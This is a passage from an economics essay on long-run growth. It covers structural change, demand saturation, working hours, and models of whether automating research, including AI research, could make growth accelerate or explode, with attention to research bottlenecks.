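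Horii's result requires that new goods keep arriving, that each good get cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and that very old goods take only a limited share of spending. These conditions are weaker than requiring the number of goods to grow by a constant percentage, and unlike Jones's theory, they don't require a growing population. But each year's new goods have to take the same share of spending as the previous year's did, despite a growing list of older alternatives. The theory would also have to explain why growth did not rise when research effort rose 23-fold.

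### Cotton, steel and cars

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) follows demand for three American products through most of their history. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. In the twentieth century, productivity kept rising but employment fell. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. The number in steelmaking fell from over 500,000 to 100,000 in the same period.

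Bessen explains the reversal with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in purchases when the price falls by 1 percent. When cloth is very expensive, people buy only what they need most. As it gets cheaper they buy a second set of clothes, and later curtains. Eventually most uses for cloth are worth more than its price, and a further price cut sells hardly any more. If prices fall as fast as productivity rises, and incomes stay the same, then:

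growth of jobs = (price elasticity − 1) × growth of output per hour

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to Bessen's estimates.

| Product | Early price elasticity | Late price elasticity | Change in jobs from 1 percent higher productivity, early, % | Same, late, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | +1.13 | −0.98 |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | +2.49 | −0.84 |
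| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | +5.77 | −0.85 |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough. They assume that the values people place on different uses of a product follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve. That shape guarantees an elasticity above one at high prices and below one at low prices, so the data mainly determine when elasticity fell below one. Imports also reduced employment in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982. Still, the fitted curves follow actual consumption closely over more than a century, and the pattern needs some explanation, since the same kind of progress first created jobs in these industries and later destroyed them.

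Neither Baumol's theory nor a fixed Engel curve explains why manufacturing employment first rose and then fell. Productivity grew faster in cotton mills than on grain farms in the nineteenth century, and with σ below one this should have moved workers out of the mills. If cloth is always a necessity, demand for it should not have soared as incomes rose. Foellmi and Zweimüller's model does allow a luxury to become a necessity, but Bessen objects that the timing depended more on inventions than on people having satisfied their other wants. Cotton consumption took off after American mills adopted the power loom in 1814, steel after the Bessemer process arrived in 1856, and cars after Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913. Prices also changed far more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, income per person rose thirtyfold, while the inflation-adjusted price of cotton cloth fell roughly a thousandfold.

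These histories help explain why no single technology raised growth permanently. When a product takes a small part of the budget, its price elasticity of demand nearly equals σ, so the weight of its industry's progress in national growth rises until that elasticity drops below one, then falls. Cotton, steel and cars each went through this cycle at a different time, and employment in carmaking peaked nearly a century after employment in textiles.

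### How much of the shift comes from income

Spending can shift away from an industry because its product got cheaper, as in Baumol's theory, or because people got richer, as in Engel's. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimates the size of both effects using household surveys from the United States and India and employment records from 39 countries since the Second World War. For the average American household, it estimates an income elasticity of 0.37 for farm products, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services.

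They then used estimates from the 39 countries to calculate how far changes in income and prices could each account for the movement of workers within countries.

| Employment shift | Income alone, % | Prices alone, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farming relative to manufacturing | 98 | 2 |
| Services relative to manufacturing | 84 | 27 |

The second row adds up to more than 100 because the two effects are not independent and partly offset each other. Income would still account for 73 percent of the shift between services and manufacturing if the whole excess were subtracted from its share. The percentages are shares of the shifts that the model predicts, and its predictions are less accurate for services than for farming.

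Other studies give prices a larger role. Timo Boppart (2014) found that income and prices contributed about equally to the American shift toward services, and Foerster and colleagues later found the same for consumer spending. Much of the disagreement comes from how the equations treat price sensitivity. Boppart's make demand for services less sensitive to price as the economy grows, which increases the share of the shift attributed to prices, while Comin and colleagues hold that sensitivity constant. When Comin and colleagues tested equations like Boppart's on artificial data, the price effect looked four times as large as with their own. Older models also understated the role of income, because they assumed that its effect on budgets fades as people get rich. In the household data, that effect doesn't fade noticeably, and the estimates are similar for Americans above and below the median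 income.

So income probably explains at least half of the shift toward services and nearly all of the decline of farming relative to manufacturing. A more exact estimate would depend on choosing between equations that are hard to distinguish with the data.

### When saturation slows growth

A shift in spending lowers national growth only if the new industries improve more slowly than the old ones, whether income or prices cause the shift. In this respect, saturation works the same way as the cost disease. Duernecker and colleagues estimate that such shifts lower TFP growth by 0.24 points a year. This figure already includes shifts caused by rising income, so adding a separate loss from saturated demand for food or cars would count part of the same loss twice. Bessen's late-stage industries, where cheaper products bring in less revenue, are also examples of σ below one.

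Baumol's mechanism shifts spending only when some industries improve faster than others, whereas rising income would move people from food to health care even if both improved at the same rate. This income effect makes fast progress in a few industries somewhat less useful than the cost disease alone implies, because cheaper manufactured goods raise real incomes and people spend much of the gain on services, many of which improve slowly.

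Foellmi and Zweimüller show that slow-improving goods need not slow growth forever. If costs fall for some goods but not others, regardless of how urgently people want them, the stagnant goods eventually become too expensive to sell and new goods replace them, so stagnant goods keep a constant share of the economy. Growth speeds up or slows down only if the goods people want next are systematically easier or harder to improve than the ones they already have. They may be harder, since hospitals and schools have improved slowly and people want more of both as they get richer, though telecommunications is a large exception.

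A shortage of new goods could separately limit growth, even if every industry improved at the same rate. Many of the one-time improvements Gordon describes fit this account. But there is little evidence that new goods have arrived too slowly. And if companies failed to invent things that people would have bought, the cause of the shortage would be on the supply side.

### Keynes's forecast and the fall in working hours

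If people wanted little more of anything, they could take the benefits of progress as free time. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted something close to this in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He expected living standards in the advanced countries to be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and suggested that people might then work fifteen hours a week. He thought absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, would largely be met, but that relative needs, which people satisfy by being better off than others, might have no limit.

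Keynes's income forecast was good. American income per person rose about sixfold between 1929 and 2014. His forecast for working hours was far too low. Americans in full-time work put in about 47 hours a week in 1930, and hours would have to fall by about 1.1 percent a year to reach his forecast of 15 in a century. Weekly hours per worker have fallen by only about 0.3 percent a year since 1830, according to data in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016). The paper concludes that Keynes predicted the direction correctly but was badly wrong about the size.

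Hours worked per person have fallen by 0.3 to 0.5 percent a year in most rich countries over the past century or more, which roughly halves them in 150 to 200 years. Boppart and Krusell explain this by two opposing effects of higher wages. An hour off work costs more in lost pay, which encourages people to work longer, but people with higher incomes can also afford more time off. Hours fall slowly because the second effect is slightly stronger. In their model, people take a constant fraction v of productivity growth as leisure:

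growth of hours per person = −v × growth of output per hour

growth of output per person = (1 − v) × growth of output per hour

If output per hour grows by 2.4 percent a year and hours fall by 0.4 percent, output per person grows by 2 percent, and v, the share of productivity growth taken as shorter hours, is one-sixth. If wants were completely satisfied, v would be close to one, because people would use all further progress to work less and output per person would stop growing. Historically, v has been much closer to zero.

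The fall in working hours still had a considerable effect on income. Hours worked per American aged 14 or over fell by about 0.29 percent a year between 1900 and 2005, or about a quarter in total. If hours had not fallen, and the additional hours had been as productive as the rest, output per person would have grown nearly 0.3 percentage points a year faster. That is more than the 0.16 points by which reallocation slowed labour productivity growth after 1949.

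Most of the American decline in working hours came before 1950. Average hours per person of working age have had no clear trend since then, because more women took jobs while the average worker's week got shorter. Leisure therefore cannot explain why the computer failed to raise American growth permanently, but it may matter more from now on. Hours per worker fell by about 0.2 percent a year from 1970 to 2015, and if the share of people in work has stopped rising, income will grow more slowly than output per hour by about that much. *Labor supply when productivity keeps growing* (Boppart, Krusell and Olsson, 2023) extends the trend to a distant future in which hours approach zero while hourly wages keep rising.

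### Rich households and weak spending

Keynes called the rich "our advance guard" because they already live with the abundance that everyone else might reach later. If wants have a limit, the spending of the rich should show it first. Comin and colleagues' household data show no such limit among Americans with above-average incomes, who buy more services as they get richer, much as poorer households do. But half the population is above the median, and household surveys include few of the very richest people, so the data are weak evidence about spending at ten or a hundred times the average income.

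Rich households save a larger share of their income than others, perhaps because they are running out of things to buy, but people also save to leave money to their children, gain influence, or stay ahead of other rich people. Saving does not reduce total spending if companies borrow the money to build factories or develop products. Some of what the rich buy, such as a house on a particular beach, is in fixed supply. Spending more on it raises the price without adding to output, so growth could slow even if people's wants had no limit.

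Economists usually treat weak spending as a short-run problem, but Aoki and Yoshikawa treat demand as a limit on growth over decades. A lasting shortage of spending should leave workers unemployed and factories idle. That happened for a time in the 1930s, but not in the slowdown after 1973, when employment grew strongly but output per hour grew slowly. Weak demand could have contributed to the slowdown by discouraging companies from investing in research and new equipment, but research effort kept rising throughout.

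## What automating research would do to rising idea costs

Harder-to-find ideas hold growth down only if research effort cannot keep rising to compensate, so this explanation depends more than the others on who does the research. In Jones's theory, the supply of researchers ultimately depends on population, and higher incomes in rich countries no longer lead to larger populations, though they can pay for more machines. If machines could do research, growth would again increase the supply of researchers, as it did for most of history.

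### When more output meant more inventors

Extra output once produced extra inventors because it fed more people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of this from two assumptions. One is that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many other people there are, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. The other comes from Thomas Malthus: when technology improves, population rises until income per person falls back to its old level. Together they give:

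growth rate of population = constant × population

A population twice as large grows twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Kremer compared population with its growth rate in 37 periods between one million BC and the 1980s. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points a year faster, and the fitted line passes close to zero growth at zero population, as the model predicts. According to *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

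The early population figures are little better than informed guesses, though Kremer points out that random errors in them would hide the pattern rather than create it. Societies isolated from each other provide a separate test, and those that started with more people had faster technological change.

The loop can also survive Jones's assumption that ideas get harder to find. More people on the same land produce less each, so technology has to improve to keep income constant. A 1 percent rise in population requires a rise in technology equal to land's share of output, perhaps a third of a percent. Putting this into the idea production function gives:

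growth rate of technology = P^(λ − β × land's share)

P is population. Growth still accelerates if λ/β, the returns to research, exceeds land's share. With λ and β both at one, growth is proportional to population to the power of two-thirds, so it accelerates, but more slowly than in the simple model. With β at 2.6, the value implied by Fernald and Jones's figures, the exponent is only about 0.13 and growth would hardly have sped up. Either ideas were easier to find in the past or land mattered less than the model assumes, so a modern β may not apply to very different conditions.

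Population can grow only so fast, so technology eventually outpaced it and income per person began to rise. Richer families at first had more surviving children, but above a certain income they had fewer, which broke the loop. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated the old pattern and calculated, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive.

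### When output can buy researchers

Suppose machines do all the research, a constant share of output goes on buying them, and a fixed number of people do all other work. Output is then proportional to technology, A, and so is the number of machine researchers. Replacing R with A in the idea production function gives:

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as technology improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r, the returns to research, is above one. Doubling research effort has to more than double technology, because the extra technology supplies the next doubling of effort. Aghion and colleagues show that technology in this case becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. No real economy could reach infinite technology, so in practice a singularity means that growth becomes extremely fast before something outside the model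 stops it.

For the economy as a whole, r is 0.38, far below one, so buying researchers with output would slow the decline in growth but not prevent it. Assuming no duplication of effort, each doubling of technology would cut the growth rate to about a third of its previous level, compared with a sixth if the number of human researchers were fixed.

The result changes if machines can do other work too. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider an economy in which machines can replace people everywhere, so that output equals A × K^b. K is the stock of machines of all kinds, including AI workers, and b is the percentage by which output rises if the stock rises by 1 percent and technology stays the same. More machines also do more research, which eventually raises technology by another r percent. Output therefore rises by r + b percent for each 1 percent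 increase in machines, and growth is explosive if:

r + b > 1

Otherwise each round of investment adds proportionally less to output than the last, and growth fades.

Erdil and Besiroglu take an r of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, so b has to exceed 0.68. The usual argument for a b of one is that a second set of identical factories, with identical AI workers, should double output. If b is one, doubling the machines raises output about 2.5-fold once the gains from research are included. Shortages of land or energy would make b smaller. At 0.4, roughly capital's share of income today, doubling the machines raises output only 1.65-fold, and the loop weakens.

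If b is one, costlier ideas cannot stop the loop as long as research still produces something, but they slow it a great deal. Suppose growth rises by e percent for every 1 percent rise in output. Output becomes infinite after:

time to singularity = 1 / (e × starting growth rate)

Here e is r + b − 1, so it equals r when b is one. An economy that starts out growing 10 percent a year would take 10 years if r is one and 31 years if r is 0.32.

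Machines need not do everything, at least if σ is one. Aghion and colleagues work out the case in which people still do some of the tasks in both research and production. In the notation used here, growth is explosive if:

r × automated share of research + automated share of production > 1

(Philip Trammell later found a mistake in the last step of the published proof and supplied a correct one.) As in Zeira's model, the automated share of production equals capital's share of income. Automating all research at an r of 0.32, with production left as it is, gives 0.32 + 0.4 = 0.72, so complete automation of research would not make growth explosive by itself. If the labour force grew by 1 percent a year, it would still raise long-run growth in output per person to about 1.1 percent, compared with 0.5 percent if people did all the research.

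### A jump, a faster steady rate or an explosion

The claim that AI will "speed up research" can mean three things for growth, which differ sharply when σ is below one. If machines take over a fixed share of research tasks and stop there, the result is a one-time jump, because the remaining tasks limit total research however many machines there are. With half the tasks automated, σ at 0.5, and people concentrating on the other half, research effort can at most quadruple. If r is 0.38, that quadrupling leaves technology about 69 percent higher in the long run. Growth is faster during the transition, then returns to its old rate.

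A lasting increase in growth requires automation to continue. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers can keep concentrating on fewer of them. Aghion and colleagues' result becomes:

growth of technology = r × [x/(1 − σ) + growth in the number of researchers]

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year and r is 0.38. Without automation, technology grows by 0.38 percent a year. If machines also take over 2 percent of the remaining research tasks each year and σ is 0.5, technology grows by 1.9 percent a year. Automation at this pace would replace most of the growth that now comes from hiring a rising share of the workforce as researchers, but growth would not accelerate.

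Explosive growth requires output or technology to feed back into research effort. Even then, Aghion and colleagues distinguish growth that keeps accelerating but stays finite from growth that reaches a singularity. If machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate set elsewhere, growth accelerates without a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that recent economic models make singularities look too easy to reach. A singularity requires the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build to fall rapidly towards zero. If that interval never fell below three months, growth could accelerate for ever and still be finite on every date.

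Erdil and Besiroglu use "explosive" more loosely, for any growth in world output above 30 percent a year. Their second model reaches that rate without new ideas, because companies can build AI workers much faster than people can raise children. If an AI system that does the work of an average American worker costs $15,000 to build, an economy that invests about 20 percent of its output grows by a constant 30 percent a year. The $15,000 figure comes from a guess that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that software could match its efficiency, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

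### Feedback between software, chips and the rest of the economy

Research in general has an r of about one-third, but AI research may have much higher returns. AI companies already have AI do part of that research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI speeding up the company's development work, but says no system can yet design and build its successor alone.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several kinds of research that help each other. Software research finds better training methods and code, so that the same chips do more. Hardware research makes chips that do more computing per dollar. General research improves technology in the rest of the economy, and higher output pays for more chips. Call the total amount of work that AI systems can do machine labour. It grows as all these things improve:

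growth of machine labour = growth of software + growth of hardware quality + growth of output

Machine labour then feeds back into each of them. If the number of human researchers is fixed and σ is one, a technology's growth rate equals its returns to research, times the share of that research machines do, times the growth rate of machine labour. Better technology also attracts investment, which raises output further. With labour's share of income at 0.6, a 1 percent improvement in general technology eventually raises output by 1/0.6, or 1.67 percent. Automating part of the work in production also raises output directly.

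Adding up these effects shows how much new machine labour a 1 percent increase in machine labour eventually generates. Growth is explosive if the answer is more than 1 percent:

(s × software returns) + (h × hardware returns) + (g × general returns / 0.6) + p > 1

The letters s, h and g are the automated shares of software, hardware and general research, and p is the automated share of labour's tasks in production. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the returns at about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research.

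| Part of the economy | Contribution if fully automated | If 13.3 percent automated everywhere | If software is fully automated and the rest 5 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software research | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 5.00 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| General research | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Production | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Total (before rounding) | 7.53 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If machines do the same share of the work everywhere, the threshold is 1/7.53, or about 13 percent. Hardware accounts for two-thirds of the 7.53. If hardware research had returns of 1 instead of 5, the threshold would be 28 percent. Without any feedback from software or hardware, it would be 65 percent.

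Automating only software research brings the total to exactly 1, so software would improve at a constant rate. Progress would slow if returns were slightly below 1 and explode if they were slightly above. Frontier growth would not change in either case, because machines would do no work outside software.

A little automation in the other sectors removes the knife edge. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrate their simulation to recent trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in the other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Growth explodes because the total in the table is 1.33, and it explodes so soon largely because of the starting speed. Under the formula for the time to a singularity, a process that starts ten times as fast gets there in a tenth of the time, and AI technology already improves far faster than the economy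 grows. The simulation assumes full automation of software research and does not predict when companies will achieve it.

The singularity in this scenario is mostly in machine labour, and output grows much more slowly. At 5 percent automation, doubling machine labour eventually raises output by about 5 percent, and a thousandfold increase raises it by about 70 percent. If machine labour doubled every year, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth once investment had caught up, far more than steam or computers did.

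These calculations assume that σ is one, which means that adding machines can always partly make up for a shortage of people. If σ were below one, automating a fixed 5 percent of tasks would soon stop helping. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that their result still holds despite such bottlenecks if machines take over further tasks fast enough.

### The returns to software and hardware research

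The software-led scenario is sensitive to the returns to software research. If machines do 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the scenario requires returns above about 0.67. If returns are 0.5, machines would have to do nearly 8 percent of that work.

Economists estimate these returns the same way they estimate r for the whole economy. If the computing power needed for a fixed result halves every year while research effort doubles every year, r is one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and adds a new one.

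| Estimate by | Software studied | Central estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted for AI research | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

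Every central estimate is well above the 0.32 for the general economy, and most are above one. But nearly all the ranges include one, so the data do not show whether software research could sustain an acceleration by itself. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that it could at about 50 percent, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

These estimates may also credit researchers with progress that came from having more computers. AI companies have expanded their staff and computing power at the same time, and researchers use much of that power for experiments. Tadepalli's figure divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold, since these are continuous rates) by research staff growth of 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). Counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort raises the 0.86 to 1.15 and lowers the returns to 0.8.

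How much automating research would help depends on whether extra researchers can make progress without more computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model gives 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes. The other version, which accounts for the need to scale up experiments as the largest models grow, gives roughly zero. It is hard to choose between these versions with only eleven years of data from four companies.

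Evidence for high returns in hardware is stronger. Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 for transistors implies an r of 5 if there is no duplication of effort. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from about 5, then reduce it to 3 because thinking makes up perhaps 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research. They double that to 6 because more computing also allows companies to train more capable models, then cut it to 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. These adjustments are rough, and engineers may be approaching the physical limits of current chip designs, but returns could fall a long way and still be above one. Returns in both hardware and software would eventually have to fall, so progress would level off after any acceleration.

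### Efficiency as population growth for machines

Using a single number for returns also assumes that many weak researchers can replace a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that this would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Running more copies of an AI system does not help with a task that none of them can do.

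Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that machines can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Tadepalli holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed in the model to test whether software progress could keep accelerating anyway.

Efficiency gains act like population growth for machine researchers. If an AI researcher needs half as much computing power to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Without efficiency gains, automating more tasks only spreads the same machines over more work, and total research can never exceed what the existing people and machines can do between them. Without capability gains, the tasks that only people can do hold everything back, as in Baumol's theory. Progress accelerates only if both of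 these are above one:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort]

Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, just above the threshold. Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones machines can do. Tadepalli instead uses the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes successfully 50 percent of the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The variation in task lengths in the tests suggests that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work.

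Just under half of the growth in time horizons came from better software, and the rest came from more computing power for training. If we count only the software part, the human-only share of tasks shrinks at a rate of about 1.16 a year. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45, far above one.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges. Both returns were above one in 49 percent of 200,000 draws, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent. The 49 percent depends on how wide Tadepalli made each range, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The finding about efficiency is firmer because it doesn't depend on whether either return is above one.

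Efficiency is also the input that researchers know least about. Tadepalli averages four estimates of its growth rate, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year and would put efficiency returns between 0.1 and 1.4. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that help models of any size, while the highest comes from falling prices for a few publicly available models over about a year and a half. Learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than learning all the other inputs together.

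The capability estimate of 3.45 is less certain than it looks because it relies on the distribution of long tasks, and only 15 tasks in the sample took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks over one hour lowers the estimate to about 1.4. The tests also differ from much real research in having clearer goals and automatic scoring. METR (2026), the nonprofit that runs the tests, considers the effect of AI capability on the speed of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop. It lists several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power, but finds none strong enough to rule out a long and rapid one.

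Efficiency returns slightly below one would not rule out explosive growth in the wider economy. Tadepalli leaves out better chips and higher spending on them, which would also increase the number of machine researchers. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' condition, these feedback loops allow an explosion with software returns as low as 0.67, and most of Tadepalli's range for efficiency returns lies above that. The loops can make up for slow efficiency gains, but not for research that machines still cannot do.

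## Which parts of research would remain slow

Some steps in research take time no matter how well people think. A drug company has to treat patients and wait to see how they do, a physicist needs time on a particle accelerator, and an AI company can run only as many experiments as its chips allow. Someone also has to decide which questions are worth asking. If these steps are weak links, they will limit how much automation speeds up discovery.

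### Research as a list of tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory or company with a fixed research budget. People can do every task, and machines, which include microscopes and accelerators as well as AI, can do some of them. The laboratory uses a machine only where it is cheaper than a person, and divides its budget to make the fastest possible progress.

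The gain from AI depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ). Written in terms of σ, the formula is:

speed-up = [(m₁/m₀) × s × q^(σ − 1) + h × (1 − s)]^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here m₀ and m₁ are the shares of all tasks that machines do before and after the change, and q is how many times more productive the machines become. Machines' initial share of the research budget is s, and h is the fraction of their original tasks that people keep. When σ is below one, better machines shrink the first term in the brackets towards zero. The second term shrinks only if machines take over more tasks.

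About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, so Benjamin Jones sets s at one-third. He mostly uses a σ of 0.5 and assumes that machines already do half the tasks. Research would go 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely productive at those tasks but took over no others, or if they took over all the other tasks but became no more productive. That is far below tenfold, his threshold for "transformative" AI, which roughly matches the rise in growth after the Industrial Revolution.

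### Unlimited speed in 80 percent of people's tasks

Suppose machines take over 80 percent of the tasks that people now do, and perform these and their old tasks instantly and at no cost. People keep a fifth of their tasks, which used to take a fifth of two-thirds of the budget, or 13.3 percent. The formula becomes:

speed-up = (0.2 × 2/3)^(−2) = 7.5 × 7.5 ≈ 56

With σ at 0.5, the model works like a project whose tasks are done one after another, with each task taking the same share of the time as of the budget. The remaining tasks took 13.3 percent of the time, so eliminating all the others makes the project 7.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then spend its entire budget on the remaining tasks, 7.5 times as much as before, which makes them 7.5 times as fast.

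The second gain depends on whether more money can speed up the remaining tasks. Extra staff can analyse data sooner, but they cannot finish a five-year clinical trial in eight months. If nothing can speed up those tasks, the total gain is 7.5-fold instead of 56-fold.

The table shows how much the result depends on σ when machines are infinitely productive.

| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over | Speed-up with σ at 0.3 | With σ at 0.5 | With σ at two-thirds |
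| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 50 percent | 4.8 | 9 | 27 |
| 80 percent | 18 | 56 | 422 |
| 90 percent | 48 | 225 | 3,375 |

Machines with finite abilities achieve much less. In the 80 percent case with σ at 0.5, making machines ten times as productive speeds up research a little less than tenfold, and making them a hundred times as productive speeds it up 27-fold.

Much research equipment, such as telescopes and centrifuges, also doesn't improve with AI. If this equipment does half of the tasks that machines originally did, the speed-up falls from 56-fold to 11-fold. Even if AI then took over every human task, the speed-up would be at most 36-fold.

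These initial speed-ups fade as ideas get harder to find. If research effort across the whole economy rose 56-fold and stayed there, an r of 0.38 implies that technology would eventually be about 4.6 times what it would otherwise have been. That equals 77 years of growth at 2 percent, but growth would then return to its old rate.

### How weak the weak links are

The σ of 0.5 comes mainly from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones's 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found a σ below one in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But they estimated it from differences between the people doing the research, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well machines can make up for scarce people or experiments.

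Benjamin Jones also argues from experience. Computers do arithmetic many orders of magnitude faster than people, and statistical work in economics depends on arithmetic, yet economics has not advanced nearly as fast. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, greatly improved one step in drug design without speeding up the whole process much. These cases suggest that σ is below one, but they don't establish whether it is closer to 0.3 or two-thirds. In the table, those values give speed-ups of 18-fold and 422-fold.

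New tools can also create new work for people. The economist Bronwyn Hall, commenting on the paper, pointed out that computing transformed important tasks in particle physics, but people still did a large share of them. Estimates based on a list of today's research tasks may therefore overstate the share of future research that machines will do.

### Automating faster than the bottlenecks bind

The case against a hard limit is that machines may keep taking over the tasks that hold research back. That is how growth can still explode in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model despite bottlenecks. A ceiling that Tadepalli derives for AI research gives a sense of the speed required. With a fixed number of researchers and unlimited machine work on the automated tasks:

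maximum research = number of researchers × (human-only share of tasks)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.5, the ceiling doubles each time the share of tasks only humans can do falls by 29 percent; with σ at 0.3, the share has to fall by 38 percent. At a σ of 0.5, research can therefore double every year if machines take over 29 percent of the remaining tasks every year. For research to explode, each doubling has to take less time than the last, so machines have to take over each successive 29 percent faster. People can always have some tasks left, but their share has to shrink towards zero. Any fixed set of tasks that machines can never do would eventually stop the acceleration.

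Better thinking can also get more out of scarce experiments. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) note in *Bridging Distant Ideas* that prediction models can rank molecules or materials before anyone pays to test them. If one drug in ten now passes its trials, perfect selection would produce ten times as many successes from the same number of trials. Selection could not add more than that, because every trial would already succeed, and each trial would still take as long. Studies that Bazzichi and colleagues review found that AI sped up drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and in companies with enough expertise to reject false leads.

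### Computing power and researchers

Economists have tried to measure this kind of substitution in AI research, where the scarce input is computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ between computing power and researchers in two ways for the same four companies, and got 2.58 and roughly zero. The results differ because the two estimates use different definitions of an experiment.

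Suppose the price of computing halves relative to researchers' pay, and companies respond by using six times as much computing per researcher. That implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 2.6, so computing looks like a good substitute for people. But if a useful experiment now needs six times as much computing because the largest models have grown, each researcher is still running the same number of experiments, even though each experiment costs three times as much relative to pay. That implies a σ of zero.

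The right version depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. If computing takes half the research budget and its quantity is fixed, the effect of unlimited research labour depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour. The extra labour would add nothing if σ is zero, could at most double research output if σ is 0.5, and could increase it without limit if σ is 2.58.

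In Tadepalli's model of AI and economic growth, σ is 0.61 and describes substitution between research tasks. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the computing power used for experiments and training, so neither this value nor the simulations, in which progress accelerated 49 percent of the time, show whether a shortage of computing power would prevent acceleration.

People close to AI research disagree just as widely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall AI progress, and it reads a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project as implying about eight times. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which Redwood takes to mean working about forty times as fast. On these figures, a 1 percent increase in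 researchers' speed raises progress by about 0.43, 0.33 or 0.19 percent, respectively. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve it. For example, an AI company could cut the computing budgets of randomly chosen teams and measure how much their progress slowed.

### How much AI research machines do now

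In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the 26 percent figure as a way for the public to track how much AI contributes to building its successors. To calculate it, Anthropic divided its AI research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one.

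Even if Claude did that 26 percent instantly and for free, research would go only about 46 percent faster, assuming σ is 0.5 and labour is two-thirds of the budget. The gain would probably be smaller at AI companies, which spend a larger share of their budgets on computing.

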